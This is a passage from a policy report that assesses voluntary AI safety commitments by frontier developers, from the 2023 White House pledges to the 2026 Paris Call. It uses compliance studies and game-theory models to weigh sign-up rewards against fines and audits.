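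This result suggests that a funder should pay for something close to the outcome it wants, since taking on a patient is real work, whereas attending a meeting may change very little. It is not evidence that sign-up rewards beat compliance incentives, because taking on a patient is closer to keeping a pledge than to signing one. Only 467 of the 164,574 patients had an emergency, and with data for a single year, Lippi Bruni and colleagues could not establish cause and effect. Districts with more committed doctors may simply have agreed to larger payments, though the researchers think this unlikely because the health authorities held most of the bargaining power.

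Both environmental programmes were easy to join, and so attracted some members that changed little. The diabetes payments seem to have avoided this where doctors had to take on actual work to receive them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included having people probe their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), guarding their model weights (the numbers that would let a thief run a copy) and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers did not sign, although it is not clear that the White House asked them to.

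Signers received public credit but no money. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking a commitment. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they lasted longer than the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

Joining also required little because most of the promises about models covered few of them. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could release a weaker model without having to meet these promises, and companies that mostly did not train models had little to do. They resemble the players in Song and Han's model who sign and then leave the game.

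In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. Two researchers scored all the cases separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

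OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results by topic are below. The last two columns are an original calculation from the published scores:

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
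|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other proof of origin | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |
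| **All 30 indicators** | **53%** | **74%** | **41%** |

(Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% for the security of model weights in their text but 100% in their charts. The security row follows the text. With the charts' figure, the average would be 23%. The bottom row keeps the published totals, which follow the charts.)

The score for watermarks is high partly because half of the companies did not make audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark and received full marks. Excluding this commitment lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%.

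Companies did best on promises that required no sacrifice or helped their business. All 16 described what their AI models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every type of risk listed in the commitment, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. This is roughly what the evolutionary game models predict when the compliance incentive is zero, since signatories then keep only the promises that are worth keeping anyway. The scoring method could also explain the pattern, because scores based on public documents favour what companies like to publish, such as advertising, over security arrangements that are not normally public.

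Early signatories scored better, as in the Climate Challenge. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Two months is too short to explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. The first group also included the companies with the largest AI laboratories. Several of the later signatories used or supplied AI more than they developed it, and the same eight commitments suited them poorly.

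The study's main limitation is that it relies on what companies disclose. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish evidence, so a score of zero may mean that a company broke a promise or only that it did not report keeping it. Some silence is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. But every indicator for the commitment on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably have published more without much risk.

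The scores may also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave points for meeting a minimum standard, even when a company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A more basic problem is that the White House scores can't show whether signing changed anything. They measure how far signatories had publicly demonstrated compliance by one date, but nobody measured the same indicators before the companies signed, or for similar companies that did not sign. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members with non-members over ten years.

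Some companies rated their own compliance higher than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said that it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its scheme for paying people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both disagreements arose because the White House never defined what would count as keeping a promise, which let each company choose a definition that it already met.

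Wang and colleagues recommend specific promises that vary by type of company, and a public report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. Requiring every signatory to publish such a page would cost a funder very little. It would raise the joining cost slightly, with the largest increase for companies that have nothing to report.

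### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had also signed at the White House. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, so the signatories included companies from the Middle East, South Korea and China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other important Chinese developers, did not sign.

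The Seoul text has a deadline and a much more demanding central promise. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

As with the White House commitments, companies that signed gained recognition but no payment, and the commitments contain no penalty for a breach. Companies write their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists but can seldom check whether the company follows it.

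The deadline is one clear test of compliance. In March 2025, a month after it passed, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, though one of these, xAI, had published only a draft. The six signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

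More than a third of the original signatories appear to have missed a promise that required little more than writing a document, though most of the largest developers met it. The Seoul promise to stop is far more demanding. It is also hard to test from outside, because a company can avoid stopping by setting a high threshold or judging that its safeguards are good enough.

### The EU code of practice

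The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one voluntary way to meet their legal obligations under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and have a copyright policy. Companies that offer the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The code, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

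OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Unlike the American and Korean pledges, the code offers signatories a practical benefit. The European Commission told them to expect less paperwork and greater legal certainty, because it would judge them mainly by whether they followed the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the act and may face more requests for information. Under Article 101 of the act, the Commission also considers commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

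The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Under the act as adopted, its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the act, so a company that departs from the code but meets its legal duties in another way has not committed an offence.

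Unlike a player who refuses to commit in Han's two-player model, Meta still has to obey the act and can still be fined. By not signing, it gave up an easier way to show that it complies. The EU in effect combines a penalty that applies to everyone with a reward for signing, and the reward costs the EU hardly anything because it is mostly lighter scrutiny. A private consortium lacks the authority to copy this arrangement.

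But if the Commission gives signatories less scrutiny and rarely checks whether they follow the code, a company that signs without complying gets the same benefit as one that complies. The reward encourages compliance only if companies expect to lose it when they break the code.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list, and it is unclear why. Google,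 Meta, Amazon and xAI are on neither list.

The wording also differs. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

Developers that signed have promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They have also promised to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could refuse almost any test and still claim to have kept this promise. The promise to build mechanisms for shutting down a model is firmer. It covers models during training and internal use as well as after release, but only for operations within the developer's control. An inspector could check whether such a mechanism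 exists and works.

The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment adds little to the law in countries that have demanding standards and the staff to enforce them, and it requires nothing of signatories in countries that have no standards.

Signatories receive no payment. The declaration allows for "clear incentives" to encourage developers to put safety first, but does not specify what they are or who would pay for them. It sets no penalty for a breach and no deadline for the developers' promises. The French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

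The plans for reporting may matter more than the promises about conduct. Governments agreed to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks. Companies and governments also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents. If these channels work, they would make broken promises easier to detect, but as long as there is no penalty for breaking a promise, detection can deter companies only through embarrassment.

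### Promises missed, weakened and kept

Disputes over particular promises are often about which models a promise covers. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model.

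OpenAI gave a similar explanation in April 2025 when it released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. Given the narrow scope of the White House commitments, OpenAI may well not have broken any promise. A pledge that covers only the most advanced models gives developers a reason to say that a new model is not one of them.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It published that version in August, about three months late. In the meantime it kept releasing models, and the delay brought criticism but no formal consequence.

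Some companies have changed their pledges. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the original form of its promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

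Both changes bring the companies closer to the complier in Han's model, which takes precautions only if the other side has also signed. Under this condition, a single developer outside the pledge can lower the standards of those inside it. Critics would add that a company can always find a competitor that seems less careful, and that each company decides for itself when the condition applies.

Companies sometimes keep a pledge even when doing so has drawbacks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons, as its policy required for models above a certain level of risk. It had not established that the model was above that level but could not rule it out. The protections include filters that use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. No outside body required Anthropic to do this, so the threat of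 a fine cannot explain it. Its reputation, its staff's views and the wish to avoid a disaster are plausible reasons, but the basic game models do not include them.

A handful of cases can't show how often companies break their promises. Journalists and campaigners watch the largest developers most closely, and they notice a missing document more easily than a skipped test. A company that did poor safety work but published a polished report on time would not appear among these cases.

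### Refusal or non-compliance

The next table shows which major developers signed each pledge. It treats a company as having signed the EU code if it was among the first signatories:

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
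| Mistral AI | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | one chapter | no |

Non-compliance was the larger problem with the White House commitments. Six of these eight developers signed, but the signatories as a group publicly demonstrated only about half of what they had promised. Secrecy cannot easily explain the whole shortfall. Wang and colleagues scored 480 cases and gave no point in 224 of them. Even if companies had privately done the work in half of those 224, they would still have fallen short in almost a quarter of all cases.

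The Seoul record also shows more non-compliance than refusal. All eight developers signed, but six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from METR's list after the deadline. The comparison looks different when Chinese developers are considered, since only one was among the original signatories. An assessment of a pledge meant to slow a worldwide race would have to count the other Chinese developers as refusers.

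Refusal to sign is the more visible problem with the EU code, because Meta stayed out and xAI signed only part of it. This matters less than it would elsewhere, since the AI Act applies to both companies anyway. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether signatories follow the code, so non-compliance could still be the larger problem.

Refusal to sign has so far been a larger problem for the Paris Call than broken pledges. Four of the eight developers did not sign, and the other four signed less than a month ago, so they have had little time to break their pledges.

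The small number of signatures in Paris is harder to explain than the large number in Seoul. If companies stayed away only because of the cost of safety work, the Seoul promise to abandon a dangerous model should have deterred more of them than the loosely worded promises in Paris. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord on superintelligence two months earlier, so they do not object to all voluntary pledges. They may have been reluctant to accept oversight by national authorities, or to join a declaration that the US government had not signed. Either reason would be part of the joining cost in Han's model, but a funder would struggle to offset it with a sign-up reward because the obstacle would be political and the companies are not short of money.

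## Fitting the models to frontier AI developers

The published models measure payoffs in units with no dollar value. Cooperation costs 1 and the budget is 2, and the models don't cover whether a real funder could afford that budget. To apply them to frontier developers, a funder needs rough dollar figures for these quantities and needs to know which assumptions still hold when the players are a handful of very large companies.

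### From payoffs to observable costs

| Quantity in the models | What it could be for a frontier developer | How measurable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Joining cost (ε) | Audits, staff time, disclosure, lost freedom to change plans | Audit bills easily, lost freedom hardly at all |
| Cost of complying (c), which a false signatory saves | Time, revenue and lead over rivals | Roughly, from company accounts |
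| Benefit to others (b) | Fewer accidents that discredit the whole industry | Hardly at all |
| Sign-up reward (p) | Grants, computing time, preference in public contracts | Cash exactly, the rest roughly |
| Compliance incentive (q) | Fines, lost contracts, suspended sales, payments after an audit | Legal maximums are known, actual penalties are not |
| Per-capita budget (u) | Cash and audit staff, plus the value of legal powers | Only the cash and staff |

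Han defines the joining cost broadly, as membership fees, the effort of setting up an agreement and the burden of restrictive terms. The cash part is probably small for a large AI developer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. The evaluators' salaries would be a very small expense for such a company. Letting outsiders see unreleased models and research plans could be a far greater burden.

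Whether a burden counts as part of joining or complying matters because a sign-up reward gives a signatory no reason to keep a difficult promise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If that reading is right, Anthropic accepts the burden of joining but objects to the burden of complying. A funder facing companies like this would want a low α.

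A government's budget, in the models' sense, includes much that isn't cash, such as its power as a customer. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The government needed no incentive fund to use its purchasing power this way, but it used that power against a developer for keeping a restriction. A pledge backed by procurement would depend on what the government of the day wants from AI companies. Despite the order, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and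 third quarters.

Protection from legal liability is another non-cash reward. It would cost the regulator nothing, but the victims of accidents would bear the loss. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### What six weeks of restraint may cost

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Signatories to a pledge to delay training would make much the same sacrifice.

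Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its size. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, when the company also spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. The estimates below are original calculations from these figures:

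| Assumption about the delay | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|
| All sales stop | $7.7 billion in revenue |
| Sales keep growing, but six weeks late | $2.5 billion in revenue per quarter of lag |
| The same, at a 15% margin | $0.4 billion in profit per quarter of lag |
| All the short-notice computing power stands idle | $2.3 billion |

The first row is far too high, because Anthropic went on selling its existing models. The second assumes that revenue would otherwise keep rising by $5.4 billion a quarter and that all of this growth depends on new models. The last leaves out the other work the machines can do. It seems reasonable to put the cost between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars.

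Investors didn't react as if the delay were a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the early rise at about 8%, to $98.85. This is weak evidence that restraint does a developer no harm, because the shares were already swinging widely, having been below their $83 issue price the week before, and Amodei's essay covered much besides the delay.

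Restraint can also serve a developer's own interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face security breach in July. A company would presumably want to fix a serious security failure even without a pledge, so the true c may be lower than its accounts suggest.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model normally takes 26 weeks, including a six-week delay, a developer that skips the delay finishes in 20 weeks, which is a speed of s = 1.3 in the race model. The dilemma zone then runs from a risk of about 0.23 to 0.74. This calculation is original to this report, and the 26-week cycle is invented.

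The delay seems to postpone dangerous AI by much less than it postpones the next product. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model understates this slightly. If the delay cost $1 billion, each day gained would cost about $400 million. This calculation leaves out the better security that the delay was meant to provide, but it shows why a funder shouldn't pay developers by the number of weeks they delay.

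Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland expects such a wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. For the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes as law, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months. Pledging a waiting period may therefore delay automation much more than pledging to start one training run late, although nobody seems to have estimated what it would cost the companies.

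### When cash is not enough

Public money for AI safety has been much smaller than these costs. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic partners launched an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The two sums totaled roughly $135 million and were meant for testing and research, not for payments to developers. These are starting sums, not current budgets. Even ten times as much, divided among five developers, would give each $270 million, less than the lowest estimate in the table. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

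Suppose a hypothetical fund has $100 million a year for five developers, each of which would gain $1 billion a year by breaking its pledge. Even if the fund spends nothing on sign-up, it has only $20 million per developer for compliance, or 2% of the amount needed, so no value of α would provide enough.

A legal fine changes the sum because the regulator doesn't have to match the company's loss with its own money. Suppose it can fine each violator $1.5 billion and each case costs it $10 million:

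| Instrument | Money needed for five developers | Spent if all comply |
|---|---|---|
| Cash rewards for compliance | $5 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Penalties that cost as much as they take, as in Han's model | $5 billion in reserve | 0 |
| Legal fines | $50 million in reserve | 0 |

The table leaves out audits, which are discussed below. The fine costs the company 150 times what it costs the regulator. With enforcement this cheap, a fund that otherwise could not afford compliance at all has half its money left for other uses, so α can rise.

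The assumed fine is realistic in size. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 turnover will be about $50 billion, and the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $1.5 billion. But a case against a company with good lawyers could easily cost more than $10 million and take years. Even if the fine were certain, at a 15% discount rate $1.5 billion paid three years later is worth less than $1 billion today.

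A regulator that can afford only one case at a time might pick its target at random. If all five companies then cheat, each expects to lose only $300 million, so cheating is profitable. The regulator could instead publish the order in which it will prosecute. The first company on the list then faces the whole fine and complies, which puts the second company at the top, and so on. This works only if the companies think ahead, and the imitators in the evolutionary models don't.

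Fines may also be far too small if the prize is leadership in AI rather than a year's extra sales. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.1% of the valuation. Breaking a pledge would be profitable if it raised the company's value by more than that. In the race example with a risk of 0.6, the necessary penalty was about 13% of the prize, which would be about $160 billion if the valuation is used as the prize.

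Besides fining a developer, governments can suspend sales of its models. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. At that quarter's average rate, the company's total sales over twenty days were about $2.5 billion, so it probably lost less than that in direct revenue. A suspension that lasted until the company complied could cost it much more, particularly if customers moved to a rival.

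### Finding the breaches

If a breach is found with probability d, the expected penalty is dq, so the hypothetical $1.5 billion fine is large enough only if d is above two-thirds. Suppose each audit costs $2 million and has an independent 30% chance of finding a breach. The chance that at least one of n audits finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 66% for three audits and 76% for four, so each developer needs four. These audits cost $40 million in total. Reserving another $50 million for prosecutions leaves $10 million for sign-up rewards, so α is 10%.

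If the maximum fine were $3 billion, two audits each would be enough, and α could be 30%. Larger fines can thus replace some, but not all, audits. A company that hides a breach from one auditor will probably hide it from the next, so repeated audits may add much less than this calculation suggests.

Fining compliers by mistake is a more awkward problem. If this happens with probability f, the incentive to comply shrinks to (d − f)q. With f at 5%, the hypothetical scheme still just deters cheating, because 71% of $1.5 billion is a little over $1 billion. But each honest signatory now expects to lose $75 million a year in mistaken fines and receives a sign-up reward of only $2 million, so good appeal procedures would do far more to attract signatories than the reward.

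Anthropic's delay shows that a broken promise can be hard to detect even when the promise sounds simple. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could know that the company had not just finished a pretraining run and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. Evaluators inside the company could check its training schedule directly, so paying for them would probably improve d more than paying for another review of published documents.

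### How other assumptions move the best split

The next table returns to the two-player example with penalties (b = 2, c = 1, u = 2, ε = 4), in which compliers beat both rivals when α is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each row changes one assumption. All the figures are original calculations, using the exact version of the risk-dominance test for small populations:

| Change | Workable sign-up share α |
|---|---|
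| None | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Ten developers | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Five developers | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Four developers | no split works |
| Complying costs a quarter more | 0.31 to 0.38 |
| The institution punishes only 80% of breaches | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| It also punishes 5% of compliers by mistake | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| Staying outside the pledge costs 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.50 |

The number of developers matters because players in these models compare their payoffs with their rivals'. A complier's safety work helps every rival but not itself, which hardly affects the comparison among 100 developers but does among five. The penalty must exceed c + b/(N − 1), which is about 1 for 100 developers and 1.5 for five. If companies cared only about their own profit, a penalty just above 1 would be enough for any number of them. The best reason to assume a large population is that dozens of smaller firms also train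 models and might follow the leaders' practices. A funder concerned only with the leaders should lean towards spending on compliance.

The developers also differ from one another, so a budget that is equal per player fits them badly. Suppose one developer would gain $2 billion by cheating and another $200 million, and the institution can impose $2.4 billion in penalties in total. Equal penalties of $1.2 billion would deter only the second, while penalties proportional to the gain would deter both. Equal terms are easier to defend in court and don't reward a company for being dangerous, but they require enough enforcement to deter the most tempted signatory, which lowers α. Fines based on turnover adjust automatically, although turnover is a poor guide to temptation. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI had about 60% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue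 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, yet its valuation was close to the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was seeking.

Sign-up rewards are also hard to tailor. The last holdout may be the most valuable signatory, but if a funder pays more to holdouts, every developer has a reason to wait.

Some evidence suggests that companies imitate each other. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is close to the models' rule of copying whatever succeeds, though Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. Other behaviour looks more like direct negotiation. Parekh reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Companies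 that negotiate can each agree to sign only if the others do, which reduces the need for sign-up money and so lowers α.

A handful of companies also won't repeat these decisions often enough for long-run averages to be a good guide. Han and colleagues write that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large, path-dependent effects on AI companies and those around them. An early refusal by one large developer could therefore matter more than the long-run average, which favors spending on sign-up first.

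Pairwise pledges are a reasonable simplification when two companies are far ahead, or when they exchange something with each other, such as security warnings. The group models fit a pledge to slow down better. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) describe intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and ask for tools to pace the whole frontier. For such a pledge, the group models suggest that α can be low if the participation threshold is high and the pledge is worth joining, but not if the threshold is low.

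In the models, everybody knows what counts as a breach. Real pledges leave room for argument, and if a fifth of breaches are arguable, that has the same effect as failing to detect a fifth of them. If the institution detects 80% of breaches and 80% of those are clear, it punishes only 64% of breaches, and no split of the budget works in the example. Some vagueness may be unavoidable because safety science is immature, and Lifland thinks disputes over which models are too risky to release can't be avoided at present. A funder could still start with promises that are easy to define, such as admitting evaluators or observing a waiting period, and spend some of its sign-up money on drafting them.

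A regulator's budget is roughly fixed within a year, since its staff and funds are largely settled in advance. Over several years, however, the gain from breaking a pledge grows. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If the gain from cheating grew in proportion, a fixed penalty that had just matched it would now equal about 8% of it. The regulator would then have to move money from sign-up rewards to compliance each year, unless penalties rose with turnover. A government that can find extra money whenever it needs to prosecute can spend more of its regular budget on sign-up rewards.

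The best argument for leaving refusers unpunished, which comes from the race model, is that it spares useful innovation when the risk is low. If refusers lose something by staying out, such as access to public contracts, that loss replaces an equal amount of sign-up reward, and α falls. In the example, a loss of 0.5 would make sign-up rewards unnecessary.

### Benefits that signatories can lose

Under a fixed split, sign-up money is gone once the funder has paid it. If a signatory has to return it after a breach, the same money acts as both reward and penalty. In the two-player example, a cheater then loses p + q instead of q. Compliers beat false signatories whenever the whole budget exceeds 1, and sign-up rewards can take any share above a quarter.

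Recoverable rewards also reduce the smallest budget that works. The first two columns of figures repeat earlier results for the best split, and the last is an original calculation in which the whole budget goes to recoverable sign-up rewards:

| Joining cost ε | Penalties | Compliance rewards | Recoverable sign-up rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
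| 8 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

They do better than compliance rewards when joining is expensive, because a signatory keeps the money even if its counterpart refuses to sign. They also attract fewer empty signatures than ordinary sign-up rewards. But when detection is imperfect, the reward has to exceed c/d.

No published model with a divided budget includes sign-up rewards that can be taken back. The closest modelled version is Bova's refundable payment to auditors, and Cherry and McEvoy tested deposits that participants paid themselves. In practice, taking back a $20 million cash reward wouldn't deter a company that gains $1 billion by breaking its pledge. Benefits such as eligibility for public contracts could be worth more, and a government can withdraw them at little expense. A funder would have to write the conditions for withdrawal into the pledge, or it would face a lawsuit each time it withdrew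 a reward.

A funder that pays only after a successful audit does not have to recover any money. Han's compliance reward already works this way, except that audits in his model are free and always correct. Large developers with billions in the bank can wait a year for payment. Smaller ones may need help with audit costs at the start, so a funder could pay those costs directly and withhold the rest of the reward until they pass.

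Participation thresholds have the most theory behind them, but the version closest to current debates is only a proposal. Fudan University describes a pause that would start only if well-resourced frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. No laboratory would have to stop alone, but every essential laboratory would have a veto, and a false alarm about one of them could end the pause for all.

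Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A staged pledge could begin with verification, with developers first admitting evaluators, a relatively small burden. They would promise to slow down only once enough rivals had also admitted evaluators and the evaluators could detect a breach. The funder would spend mainly on sign-up rewards and audits in the first stage and on enforcement in the second. No published model has tested this sequence, and a developer that expected the second stage to be burdensome might refuse the first.
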